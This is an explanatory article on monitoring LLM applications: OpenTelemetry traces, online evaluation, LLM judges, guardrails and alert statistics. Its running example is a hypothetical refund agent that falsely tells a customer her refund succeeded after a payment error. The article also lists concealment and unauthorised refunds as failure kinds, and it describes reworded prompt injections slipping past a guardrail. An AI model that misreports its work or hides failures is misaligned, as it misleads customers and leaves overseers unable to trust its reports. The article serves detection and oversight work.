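# LLM observability and online evaluation in business deployments: what they detect, what they miss and who learns of it

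## What a monitoring tool records

LLM observability is the monitoring of applications built on large language models (LLMs) while people use them. Real Python's *LLM observability*, a reference entry for programmers, extends the term to prompts, document searches, tool calls and outputs. Engineers use the data to debug an application and monitor its quality, safety and cost. The practice grew out of application performance monitoring, which businesses adopted to learn whether a website was up and how fast it responded. It still uses much of the same tooling.

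Monitoring usually involves several companies. The deployer is the business that runs the application, such as a bank with a support chatbot. The model provider supplies the language model, usually through an API, an interface that the deployer's software calls over the internet. The tool vendor supplies the monitoring software. Datadog, Dynatrace and Greptime are tool vendors with products to sell, so their accounts of what monitoring can do deserve some skepticism.

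Telemetry is the data an application sends out about its own running: traces, logs (time-stamped messages) and metrics (counts and measurements). A trace records what the application did to handle one request. It consists of linked spans, each of which is one timed step, such as a model call, a document search or a tool call. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, gives each span a name, a start and end time, a status, a set of named fields called attributes, and the identifier of its parent span. A monitoring tool can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the request as a tree.

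Spans come from instrumentation, which is code wrapped around an operation. An operation without this code produces no span. When the application calls a model, the instrumentation records the time, lets the call run, copies selected fields from the request and the response, records the time again and sends the finished span to the monitoring tool.

### Why a wrong answer looks like a success

Ordinary monitoring tracks errors and slow responses. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* gives a sample span for a request to a web shop, with the route, the client's address and the status code 200, which a web server returns when it handles a request normally. These fields would be the same even if the page had displayed the wrong price.

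Language models make this gap much wider. An invented returns policy arrives with the same status code, 200, and at about the same speed as a correctly quoted one. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* requires instrumentation to leave a span's status unset if the operation ended without an error. If it ended with an error, the instrumentation should set the status to "Error" and fill in the `error.type` field. "Error" here means a software failure, such as an exception, a timeout or a server that could not respond, so a false answer does not count as one.

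Dynatrace warns customers that an "unset" status means only that nobody recorded an outcome, not that the operation succeeded. It says monitoring platforms infer health from other signals, such as HTTP codes and exceptions. That inference is often reasonable for conventional services. A payment service that cannot make a payment, for example, will usually return an error code, but a language model has no equivalent code for a wrong answer.

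A count of "Error" statuses can miss even real software errors. OpenTelemetry's *Dude, where's my error?* explains that a developer can record an exception on a span while leaving the status unset or marking it "Ok". This flexibility is useful when, for instance, the code has already handled the exception, but it means a chart of failed spans may not match a list of recorded exceptions.

Monitoring built for language models adds measurements that web monitoring lacks, chiefly the duration of each model call and the number of tokens it uses (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for). OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* recommends using these measurements to estimate the cost of a request and spot slowdowns. They will also expose an agent stuck in a loop, but they won't flag a false answer that is short, cheap and fast.

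### A refund agent and its trace

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. An agent here is an application in which a language model chooses which tools to call, receives the results, and continues until it writes a final reply. A customer asks for a refund on a £45 kettle. The application searches the retailer's policy documents and passes the returns policy to the model. The model requests an order lookup, which shows that the kettle arrived twelve days ago, well within the return window. It then requests the refund tool, but the payment service returns a server error (code 500) and issues no refund. The application passes the error to the model as text, but the model tells the customer that her refund is done and will arrive within five days.

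The table below shows the trace, with OpenTelemetry's field names and invented values. The web request is the parent of the `invoke_agent` span, which is the parent of the six spans beneath it. The `invoke_agent` span and its model and tool spans are arranged as in the coding assistant example in *Inside the LLM Call*.

| Span | Seconds | Main fields recorded by default | Status | Recorded only if the deployer opts in |
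|---|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /support/chat` | 6.1 | `http.response.status_code`: 200 | unset | |
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 6.0 | `gen_ai.operation.name`: invoke_agent; `gen_ai.agent.name`: refund-agent; `gen_ai.conversation.id` | unset | `gen_ai.input.messages`: the customer's request |
| `retrieval returns-policy` | 0.2 | `gen_ai.operation.name`: retrieval; `gen_ai.data_source.id`: returns-policy | unset | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`; `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` |
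| `chat model-a` | 1.4 | `gen_ai.request.model`: model-a; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: tool_calls | unset | `gen_ai.output.messages`: a request for the order lookup |
| `execute_tool lookup_order` | 0.3 | `gen_ai.tool.name`: lookup_order | unset | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: delivered twelve days ago |
| `chat model-a` | 1.2 | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: tool_calls | unset | `gen_ai.output.messages`: a request for the refund |
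| `execute_tool issue_refund` | 0.9 | `gen_ai.tool.name`: issue_refund; **`error.type`: 500** | **Error** | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: order number, £45 |
| `chat model-a` | 1.9 | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: stop; `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: 42 | unset | `gen_ai.output.messages`: "your refund is done" |

The failure appears in the `error.type` field on the `issue_refund` span, which the retailer gets without opting in. But the agent still produced a reply, so the `invoke_agent` span above `issue_refund` and the web request both ended without an error. A dashboard that charts failed requests would therefore not show the failure. Only an alert on tool spans, or an engineer who opens this trace, would catch it, and an alert on tool spans also fires whenever an agent hits an error, retries and succeeds.

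`error.type` shows that the refund call failed, and the trace shows that the model then wrote 42 tokens, but neither establishes that anyone misled the customer. Those tokens could be an apology and a promise that a colleague will call. A false success is an agent's claim to have completed a task when the state of the system shows that it has not. To recognise one, somebody must compare the failed call with the text of the reply, which is recorded in `gen_ai.output.messages` only if the deployer switches that on.

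Even the first clue depends on how a programmer wrote the refund function, and a small change to the retailer's code would remove it. Suppose the payment service declines the refund in a normal reply, or the refund function catches the error and returns a polite sentence about it. The instrumentation would then treat the tool call as successful, leaving the status unset and `error.type` absent. The refusal would appear only in `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, another opt-in field, so no span in the default trace would show an error.

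### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

The field names in the table come from OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for telemetry fields. Sending the data is a separate problem. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call is.

The April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for four operations: calling a model, creating embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text for search), retrieving documents, and executing a tool. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds `create_agent` and `invoke_agent`. The conventions have since grown, and by August Wang also listed spans for planning, whole workflows and operations on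 an agent's memory.

Each field has a requirement level. In a model-call span, only the operation name and the provider name are always required. The model's name is required if available, and `error.type` is required if the operation ended in an error. Token counts and the reason the model stopped writing are only recommended. In a tool span, only the operation name is always required. The tool's name is a recommended field, though it should also appear in the span's title. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.41 tightened the rule on that title.

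OpenTelemetry cautions that the provider field may not identify the real provider. Many hosting companies accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API while running other companies' models. A deployer who wants to report a fault to the model provider may have to identify the company from the model name and server address.

The opt-in fields rank below all these. For a model call, they are the system instructions (the deployer's standing orders to the model), the messages sent to the model, the messages it returned, and the definitions of the tools available to it. For a tool, they are the arguments and the result, and for a retrieval, the query and the documents. Under the specification, instrumentation should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. There are good reasons for this, since they are often large and likely to contain personal data, and storing them can raise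 costs, conflict with privacy law or require separate access rights. As a result, a deployer who installs the standard instrumentation and changes no settings can see how long each model call took and how many tokens it used, but not what the model wrote.

OpenTelemetry gives deployers three options for handling content. The default is to record none. Deployers can also put the content on the spans, which the specification describes as best suited to situations such as pre-release testing, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or are already met. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, the specification recommends storing the content elsewhere, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. In April, the specification still had a to-do note where it should have described a common way of writing these references. Turning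 on content recording can otherwise be easy. It takes one setting in VS Code Copilot, the coding assistant that *Inside the LLM Call* uses as its example.

The April specification is labelled "Development", so its names and rules may still change. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), version 1.42.0 of the general conventions moved everything on generative AI into a separate repository in June 2026, so that the group responsible could publish changes without waiting for the rest of the project. Wang checked the new repository on 21 August and found it still marked "Development", with no official release. Datadog's summaries of later newsletters mention no stable release either, though they are short and could easily omit one. Some wording has changed since April, when the specification advised against recording tool definitions by default. The later field list in OpenTelemetry's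 *Gen AI* advises only against recording their optional parts.

The unsettled names cause practical problems for deployers. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but under the specification existing instrumentation should keep emitting its old version unless the user asks for the new one. A dashboard that searches for the new name will find nothing from an application that still sends the old one, and people can easily mistake the empty chart for a lack of activity. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Zach Groves, a software engineer at Datadog, wrote that some teams believed they were sending data in the 1.37 format when they were sending older or non-standard fields, and that one widely known instrumentation library mixed new, old and custom names.

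### What a trace can leave out

By default, the trace leaves out message text, which is its largest omission. Opting in to recording content makes the trace more complete, but gaps remain. For example, the specification for the retrieval field calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but does not require the document's text. If the retailer rewrites its returns policy next month, an engineer who looks back at the trace may know which document the agent read but have no copy of what it said at the time.

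Deployers also remove or shorten text on purpose. *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* describes pipelines that redact telemetry before it leaves the deployer's network. The AI gateway from Wang's company, TrueFoundry, can export telemetry without request and response text while keeping token counts, timings and model details. Masking protects customers, but if it blanks out order numbers, a reviewer can no longer see that the agent refunded the wrong order. OpenTelemetry also lets instrumentation shorten messages, which may exceed the monitoring system's size limits. Messages are recorded in the order the application sent them, so a cut at a fixed length would keep the long returns policy at the start of the refund agent's final model call and lose the payment error at the end.

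Application code often runs tools directly, where automatic instrumentation may not reach, and the specification encourages developers to instrument these calls by hand. If the retailer's programmer had not done so, the trace would have no `issue_refund` span, only an unexplained 0.9-second gap between the second and third model calls. The second call's finish reason would still show that the model had requested a tool call, but not which tool, and nothing would show that the tool call had failed.

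Some deployers instead record at a gateway, a server through which they route all their model calls. Wang, whose company sells a gateway, says that a gateway is a good place to count tokens and measure delays, but that it gives an incomplete trace of an agent because planning, retrieval and tool work inside the application never pass through it. He adds that the conventions cannot expose the model's private reasoning, although they do have a field for the number of tokens it used for reasoning.

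Better instrumentation can fill most of these gaps, but it cannot record what happens outside the application. The refund agent's trace closes after 6.1 seconds. If the payment service had accepted the refund and the customer's bank had rejected it two days later, the trace would permanently show a successful refund. The correction would appear in the payment service's ledger, on the customer's bank statement and perhaps in a call to the retailer's support line, but not in the trace unless someone had linked it to those sources.

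### Five kinds of behavioural failure

How much these omissions matter depends on the type of failure. Five types each leave different evidence in a trace, and the table applies them to the refund agent.

| Kind | What happens | Example | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | The reply contains something false or unsupported | The agent gives the return window as 60 days; the policy allows 30 | Reply text and policy text, both opt-in |
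| Broken process | A step fails, repeats without end or never takes place | The refund call fails and the agent does not try again | `error.type`, timings and the order of spans, by default if the tool has instrumentation |
| Breach of instructions | The agent disregards a rule from the deployer or the user | The deployer requires a reason for every return; the agent never asks for one | System instructions and messages, both opt-in |
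| Unauthorised action | The agent does something it had no permission to do | The agent refunds an order that belongs to another customer | Tool arguments, opt-in, and the retailer's own record of who may do what |
| Concealment | The agent hides or misreports its own conduct | The agent refunds the wrong order and blames a system fault | Tool results set against reply text, both opt-in, and perhaps reasoning that no trace contains |

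Of the five, only broken process is likely to leave good evidence in a default trace, as one would expect from a format that grew out of monitoring for conventional software. For the other four, a deployer needs the opt-in text and a human reader or automatic scorer to judge it. OpenTelemetry defines an event for recording a scorer's result but does not do the scoring.

These categories overlap, and an unauthorised refund usually breaches an instruction too. An instruction governs how the agent does its work, while an authorisation limits what it may do to other people's money, data or systems. Concealment is the hardest to establish because it depends on why the agent wrote what it wrote. In the £45 case, the process failed first and wrong content followed. The payment error was in the model's input when it wrote its last reply, so one could also suspect concealment, but the eight spans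 would be the same whether the model lost track of the error or covered it up.

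## How live outputs are scored, blocked and flagged

A busy retailer's refund agent produces far more traces than its staff can read. Monitoring products therefore offer online evaluation, which automatically scores live production outputs, usually a sample of them. (Offline evaluation scores an application on a fixed test set, usually before release.) Before a bad score reaches a person, the tool has to either combine it with other scores, compare the result with a threshold and send an alert, or copy the trace into a queue for human review. A reviewer may then add the case to a test set. The false refund on the £45 kettle can be missed at any of these steps. The vendors' documentation explains the steps well but is not a good guide to their effectiveness.

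### Choosing which traces to score

Langfuse, an open-source monitoring tool, separates how to score an output from which outputs to score. An evaluator scores the output. A rule combines filters, a sampling rate and one or more evaluators, according to Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic*. LangChain's LangSmith works similarly. A deployer can filter for traces that called a particular tool, came from enterprise customers or received poor feedback, and then score, say, 10% of the matches, according to LangChain.

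A badly chosen filter can exclude the failure the deployer wants to find. Grafana Labs' *Configure online evaluation* lists ready-made selections of traffic, including replies without tool calls, model outputs with tool calls, and model outputs with errors. A retailer that scored only outputs with errors would probably miss the kettle case, because all three model calls ended normally even though the payment service failed.

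Sampling mainly saves money, since each output scored by a language model adds to the bill. Fiddler AI's *Configure Evaluator Downsampling* recommends it for high-traffic applications where scoring every output would cost more than the monitoring requires. BrowserStack samples 10% of traces by default and recommends 5–10% for high-volume traffic. Splunk lets deployers set different rates for different traces, so a retailer could score everything from one important customer and a fraction of the rest. At a flat 10%, the kettle trace has a 90% chance of never being scored. Rerunning the same BrowserStack rule wouldn't change the result, because the rule always includes or always excludes a given trace.

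LangSmith also has a weekly spending limit for each evaluator. When an evaluator reaches its limit, LangSmith pauses its scoring until midnight UTC on Monday unless someone raises the limit. If extra traffic from a sale used up the limit by Thursday, the weekend's traces would go unscored. LangSmith can score past traces, but only when someone sets up a new rule.

### Code checks

A code check is an ordinary program that examines a trace and returns a result. It is cheap to run and gives the same answer every time. Langfuse's *Code evaluators* (2026) recommends code for objective checks and a language model for qualities such as tone and helpfulness.

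The simplest checks look at a reply's format. Grafana, for example, can test whether a reply is valid structured data, matches a text pattern, contains a given phrase or exceeds a maximum length. These checks are useful when another program has to read the output, but a reply that falsely says "your refund is done" would pass most of them.

Other checks use tool status. Flagging every failed `issue_refund` call would raise false alarms, so the retailer could flag only traces in which no refund call succeeded and the reply contains "refund is done". That would catch the kettle case but miss replies such as "you'll have your money by Friday". It would also miss a payment error that the refund function had caught and reworded, because the call would count as successful.

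A database check avoids both problems. After the reply goes out, a program looks in the payment service's ledger for a £45 refund on that order. This is the most direct test for a false success because it doesn't rely on the agent's wording or the tool's reported status. But it needs access to a system outside the monitoring tool, which standard code checks often lack. Langfuse runs its code evaluators without outgoing network access. LangChain also blocks internet access from its default code evaluators, so a deployer needs the "advanced" kind to query a live database. With Datadog, the deployer's own software can run the check and send in the result with `submit_evaluation()`.

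Someone must still write the check, give it access to the ledger and decide when it runs. After ten seconds it might flag a genuine refund that is slow to go through, and even after an hour it would miss a later rejection by the customer's bank.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output or trace against written criteria. Datadog's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators* describes the usual arrangement. The deployer picks a model, writes instructions and marks where the tool should insert text from the trace. The judge returns true or false, a number, a category or a structured set of answers, with a short explanation if the deployer asks for one. Datadog advises giving each judge a single goal and two or three examples. An invented rubric for the refund agent might read:

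> Decide whether the final reply gives a true account of the refund. Ignore tone and spelling.
>
> PASS: What the reply says or implies about the refund agrees with the outcome of the refund calls.
>
> FAIL: The reply says or implies that the refund went through when no refund call succeeded, or says that the refund failed when it succeeded.
>
> CANNOT TELL: The trace lacks the reply or the outcome of a refund call.
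>
> Example: The only refund call returns error 500. The reply says, "You'll have your money by Friday." Answer: FAIL.
>
> Example: The first refund call returns error 500 and the second succeeds. The reply says, "Your refund is on its way." Answer: PASS.
>
> Quote the evidence for your answer.

This judge should catch the reworded promise that the phrase check missed. However, it would pass a refund on the wrong order, because the call succeeded and the reply described it accurately. To catch that error, the retailer would need to pay for another judge or check.

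The judge also needs the right part of the trace. Datadog can give it one span, a whole trace or all the traces in a user's session. If it receives only the customer's request and the final reply, it will see a polite question and a helpful answer, so it needs the payment error too. The tool-result field may not contain that error, because OpenTelemetry defines the field as the result of a successful call. The retailer would do better to include `error.type` or the messages sent to the model before its last reply. Whole traces can be long, and Datadog cuts any span field over 250 KB before sending it to the judge.

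Some questions cannot be answered even with the full trace. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence. They treat permissions as a separate kind of information, which a log of inputs and outputs may not include. Without it, a judge could read an entire refund conversation and still not know whether the agent was allowed to refund that order.

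The deployer's settings determine whether the judge's answer counts as a pass. Datadog lets the deployer choose which categories pass. If the retailer's engineers set CANNOT TELL to pass and the application later stops recording message text, the judge will return CANNOT TELL for every trace and the dashboard will show a pass rate of 100%. Datadog's sample code for combining several criteria is safer because it treats a missing answer as a failure. Grafana records a true-or-false score without a verdict unless the deployer has specified which value is a pass.

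Deployers get few of these judgements ready-made. Datadog's *Managed Evaluators* lists only two, for replies in the wrong language and for sensitive data. Datadog also offers prompt templates, such as those for prompt injection and failure to answer. But a retailer that wants to detect false refunds has to think of the problem and write the rubric itself. The retailer should then keep checking the judge against sampled traces, and Datadog advises customers to reassess the prompt and examples when the underlying model changes.

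### User feedback and complaints

Users may know things that no trace contains, such as whether a payment arrived. Langfuse's *What is LLM Observability and LLM Monitoring?* distinguishes explicit feedback, such as thumbs up or down, star ratings and comments, from implicit signals, such as retries and accepted suggestions. Langfuse stores both as scores linked to the trace.

User feedback comes too early to catch a false success. A customer who has just read that her refund is done will probably rate the conversation well, if she rates it at all. Days later she discovers the problem and phones the retailer, where an employee sees that no refund went out and issues one. Nobody learns that the agent misled her unless somebody connects the call to the earlier conversation. The retailer could build this link, because Langfuse accepts scores from a deployer's own software.

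The trace also has to still exist when the complaint arrives. By default, LangSmith keeps a trace longer once an online evaluator has scored it. Traces outside the sample may therefore expire sooner, although other actions can also extend their retention.

Users only report failures that they notice and mind. A customer who receives a refund for somebody else's order may do neither.

### Averages, thresholds and alerts

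Most alerts respond to a summary of many scores. According to LangChain's *Alerts in LangSmith*, an alert on feedback from users or online evaluators uses the average score over five or fifteen minutes. If LangSmith scores 40 refund conversations in fifteen minutes, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and one fails, the average is 0.975. An alert set to fire below 0.95 does not fire. That may be sensible for tone. For false refunds, the retailer would do better with an alert that fires on a single FAIL result, which Langfuse's alerts on category counts allow.

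Even a simple threshold depends on scores having a consistent meaning. OpenTelemetry has standard fields for a score's name, value, label and explanation, but warns that a value of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. A chart that averages scores from both systems would be meaningless.

Missing scores can cause more trouble than bad ones because they may not trigger an alert. According to Langfuse's *Alerts*, Langfuse treats missing data as zero by default. If the retailer's alert fires when the failure rate rises above 5% and the judge stops working, Langfuse will read the failure rate as 0% and report "OK". An alert set to fire when the pass rate falls below 95% would go off, because the pass rate would also be read as 0%. To change the default, the deployer has to choose another setting, such as a notification after a sustained lack of data.

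A triggered alert may not get anyone's attention. By default, Langfuse sends one message when an alert changes severity and no reminders while the problem continues, so the message about a failure that starts on Friday night may be far up the chat channel by Monday. If five deliveries in a row fail, Langfuse disables the connection until someone turns it back on. LangSmith holds back a repeat alert for an hour if the first one still has an open incident in PagerDuty, a service that notifies on-call engineers.

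When a deployer sends a test alert to another system through LangSmith's webhook option, LangSmith reports successful delivery even if that system rejected the message. LangChain tells customers to check the receiving system. Each LangSmith alert also covers only one project or environment, so a second agent has no alerts until someone creates them.

### Drift statistics

Drift is a change over time in an application's inputs, outputs or scores. A drift statistic compares a current period with a baseline, rather than assessing individual replies as a judge does. A large difference gives engineers a reason to investigate.

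A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), long familiar from credit scoring. The analyst sorts replies into categories and computes

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is a category's share of the baseline, a is its current share and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all the categories. If a category's share rises, both factors are positive, and if it falls, both are negative, so every change adds to the total. Identical distributions give zero. By custom, analysts treat 0.1 as a warning level.

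Suppose the refund agent used to refuse 5% of requests and now refuses 10%.

| Reply | e | a | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.0347 |
| Does not refuse | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.054 | 0.0027 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.0374 |

The index is about 0.037, well below the warning level of 0.1, although refusals have doubled from 5% to 10%. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent would refuse 500 more requests without triggering a warning. The refusal rate would have to reach about 14% before the index crossed 0.1. A simple alert at a refusal rate of 8% would have fired much earlier.

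Rare failures affect the index even less. If false refunds rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% of replies, the index would be about 0.021. The index can't be calculated for a new kind of failure, because its baseline share is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Analysts usually merge categories or replace the zero with a small number, and the result depends partly on that choice.

The baseline may already contain errors. If the agent has been inventing refunds at a steady rate since launch, there is no drift to detect. A false refund may also leave a trace that looks normal. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent System Operations* that conventional methods for finding abnormal patterns in logs are inadequate for failures specific to agents.

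The built-in alerts in Langfuse and LangSmith compare a metric with a fixed threshold and do not calculate an index like the PSI. The closest feature is probably one that Langfuse (2026) announced on 2 September. It lets customers create alerts from an evaluator's page and watch category counts for changes in topics or failures. A deployer who wants the PSI may have to export the scores and calculate it separately.

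### Review queues and test sets

Someone has to read traces to find out why a metric changed. Monitoring products provide annotation queues, where people score traces and comment on them. Staff can add traces to a queue by hand, or the tool can add them automatically.

Datadog's *Automation Rules* caps the sample automatically sent to a review queue at 5% of matching traces and the queue at 1,000 records, after which the automation pauses. If a judge failed 200 refund replies in a day and a rule selected those failures, reviewers would receive about ten of them. The rule examines one span at a time, so it cannot look for a failed refund in one span and a claim of success in another. It also applies only to new traces, so an engineer who writes a rule after an incident will have to find the traces from that incident by hand.

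In LangSmith, reviewers fill in a rubric for a single run or a whole conversation, according to LangChain. Langfuse also lets reviewers write the answer that the model should have given and measure how often they agree with the judge. The deployer can use their labels to recalibrate the judge. Reviewers who see only traces that the judge failed can find its false alarms, but to find its misses they also need traces that it passed or never scored.

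Engineers can add a confirmed failure to a dataset for offline evaluation and test the next version of the agent on it. Datadog can fill a dataset automatically, up to 20,000 records. LangSmith's shortcut for sending reviewed items to a default dataset works for single runs but not whole conversations, so a failure that develops over several messages takes more effort to save.

If the engineers save only the customer's message from the kettle case and replay it while the payment service is working, the refund will succeed and the agent will pass. The test has to reproduce the server error as well. Somebody at the retailer also still has to send the customer her £45, since adding her case to a test set doesn't refund her.

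### How guardrails work

Online evaluation usually happens after the user has received the reply, whereas a guardrail is a check that runs during the request and can block, rewrite or flag an input, output or tool call. A guardrail can screen the user's message before it reaches the model, what passes between the model and its tools, or the reply before anyone reads it.

Google Cloud's Model Armor screens user inputs and model outputs for harmful content, sensitive data and prompt injection, which is text written to make a model disregard its instructions. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, it can also screen traffic to and from Google's remote MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock Guardrails, which has separate policies for harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words, sensitive information and "contextual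 grounding", which checks whether the source material supports a reply.

Some of these checks are plain rules, such as a word filter that checks text against a list. Others use a classifier, a model that estimates how likely text is to belong to each of a set of categories. The deployer sets how confident the classifier must be before the guardrail acts.

Filter settings with the same name can have opposite effects in different products. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter with its strength set to HIGH blocks text even when the classifier has only LOW confidence that the text is violent. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the "High" setting flags only content with a high likelihood of a violation, while "Low and above" flags much more. An engineer who moved from Bedrock to Model Armor and kept the setting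 on "high" would go from a strict filter to a permissive one. Strict filters also block more harmless messages. A strict violence filter might, for example, block a customer's complaint that her kettle exploded and nearly killed her.

Deployers also choose what happens after a detection. Bedrock can block the text and substitute a prepared message, mask personal details, or take no action and report what it found. AWS recommends the last option, "detect mode", for trying out a guardrail before it affects customers. Google Cloud's Model Armor can likewise either inspect only or inspect and block. Logging the results is a separate, optional setting, so a deployer who chose inspection only and left logging off would neither stop a harmful message nor find the detection in Google's logging service.

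AWS also offers an API that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check but never blocks anything itself, according to *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. Developers decide how to respond to the scores and have to write the code that does so. They can apply different checks at different steps of an agent's work.

The filters for harmful content would not block "your refund is done", because nothing in the sentence is harmful. A grounding check might catch the false claim if the application gave it the payment error as source material. Plain code in the retailer's application would be more dependable. If a refund call failed, the code could replace the model's reply with a fixed message promising that a colleague will call. It could also check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer before issuing any refund, which would stop an unauthorised payment.

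### What a trigger count measures

Guardrail dashboards usually show how often the guardrail acted. In Amazon Bedrock, this metric is `InvocationsIntervened`, which AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* defines as the number of invocations in which guardrails intervened. AWS's help site, re:Post, explains how to set an alarm on it.

This number counts blocked messages, though people can easily mistake it for a count of attacks. It includes harmless messages that the guardrail blocks by mistake and excludes attacks that get through. If a user sends the same blocked message five times, the number rises by five.

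Suppose attackers send the refund agent 100 prompt injections in a week. The guardrail blocks 60 of them and 20 harmless messages, so the dashboard shows 80 blocked messages. The next week, the attackers send another 100 with better wording. The guardrail blocks only 30 of these and another 20 harmless messages, so the count falls to 50. The drop looks like an improvement, but the number of attacks that reached the model has risen from 40 to 70.

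A rise is just as ambiguous, since it could mean more attacks, more traffic, a new model whose replies set off the filters more often, or a stricter threshold. AWS lets deployers break the count down by input and output, type of policy and guardrail version, which helps to separate these explanations. Dividing the count by total invocations adjusts for growth in traffic. If the rise begins when a new guardrail version goes live, the new settings are the likely cause. If it appears only in outputs and the guardrail hasn't changed, the model is the more likely cause, though users may also have started asking different questions. None of these breakdowns counts missed cases. To estimate those, people have to label a sample of the messages that the guardrail let through.

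It is also unclear whether AWS's definition of an intervention includes detections in detect mode, where the guardrail takes no action. Bedrock counts throttled requests, which it rejects because too many have arrived at once, separately from invocations and errors. If the retailer's application sends messages to the model whenever the guardrail is unavailable, a surge in traffic could let unscreened messages through without raising the trigger count.

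## What sampling and imperfect scorers can establish

Before anyone can learn of a failure from a monitoring tool, the tool has to score the conversation, the scorer has to flag it, and somebody has to read the alert. The average number of failures that people see is therefore a product:

failures seen = failures that occur × share scored × sensitivity × share of alerts reviewed

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a scorer flags. Specificity, the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged, does not appear in the product but largely determines how many alerts reviewers receive.

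### The chance that anyone sees a failure

Suppose the refund agent handles one million conversations a month and invents a refund in 1 of every 10,000. The retailer scores a random 5% of conversations with an LLM judge that has a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.99, and its staff read a tenth of the alerts. The monthly averages are:

| Stage | False refunds | Acceptable conversations |
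|---|---|---|
| Occur | 100 | 999,900 |
| Scored | 5 | 49,995 |
| Flagged | 1 | about 500 |
| Read by a person | 0.1 | about 50 |

Each false refund has a 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001 chance of reaching a reviewer. The chance that reviewers see at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. On average, they would see the first one after about ten months, and by then the agent would have misled about 1,000 customers.

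A sensitivity of 0.20 is low but plausible. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports roughly that figure for the automated quality gate on a food-ordering agent. Raising sensitivity to 0.80 would increase the monthly chance of seeing a case from 9.5% to 33%. With sensitivity still at 0.20, reading every alert would increase the chance to 63%, but would mean reading 500 alerts instead of 50. Scoring all the traffic and still reading a tenth of the alerts would increase it to 87%, but would mean reading about 1,000.

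Only about one alert in 500 is real, because the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations and these far outnumber false refunds. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that may break the site's rules. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false. If the retailer's judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable conversations instead of 1%, false alarms would fall from 500 to 50, and the staff who now read a tenth of the alerts could read nearly all of them.

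### Estimating the failure rate from the reported rate

A retailer that cannot find individual cases might still want to know how common they are. The judge's reported rate, the share of scored conversations that it flags, mixes real failures with false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

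true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A more common failure might affect 1% of conversations. In every 10,000 conversations, the judge would then flag 20 of the 100 failures and 99 of the 9,900 acceptable conversations, so the reported rate would be 1.19%. The estimator recovers the true rate: (0.0119 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0019 / 0.19 = 0.01.

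The reported rate is close to the true rate here only by coincidence. With no failures, it would still be 1.00%. If failures doubled to 2%, it would be 1.38%. A dashboard that plots the reported rate would show that doubling as a rise of less than 0.2 percentage points.

The correction is also very sensitive to the assumed specificity. If the retailer assumes a specificity of 0.985 rather than 0.99, the same reported rate gives an estimate of (0.0119 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.985 − 1), or about −1.7%, which is impossible. If it assumes 0.995, the estimate is 3.5%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that a negative estimate means the reported rate could not have come from the assumed error rates, perhaps because those error rates were measured on a different population. Chance can also produce a negative estimate in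 small samples.

Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so whenever the reported rate is below its judge's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. This avoids an impossible negative rate, but a zero obtained this way is not evidence that there were no cases.

Edwards and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of the estimate. If the retailer has 50,000 scored conversations and measured the judge's error rates on 100 known failures and 1,000 known acceptable conversations, the estimate of 1% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be zero or 4%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from measuring specificity on only 1,000 conversations, so the retailer should label more acceptable conversations; scoring more traffic would barely help. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge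 Evaluations* (2025) offers a method for allocating labels to narrow the confidence interval.

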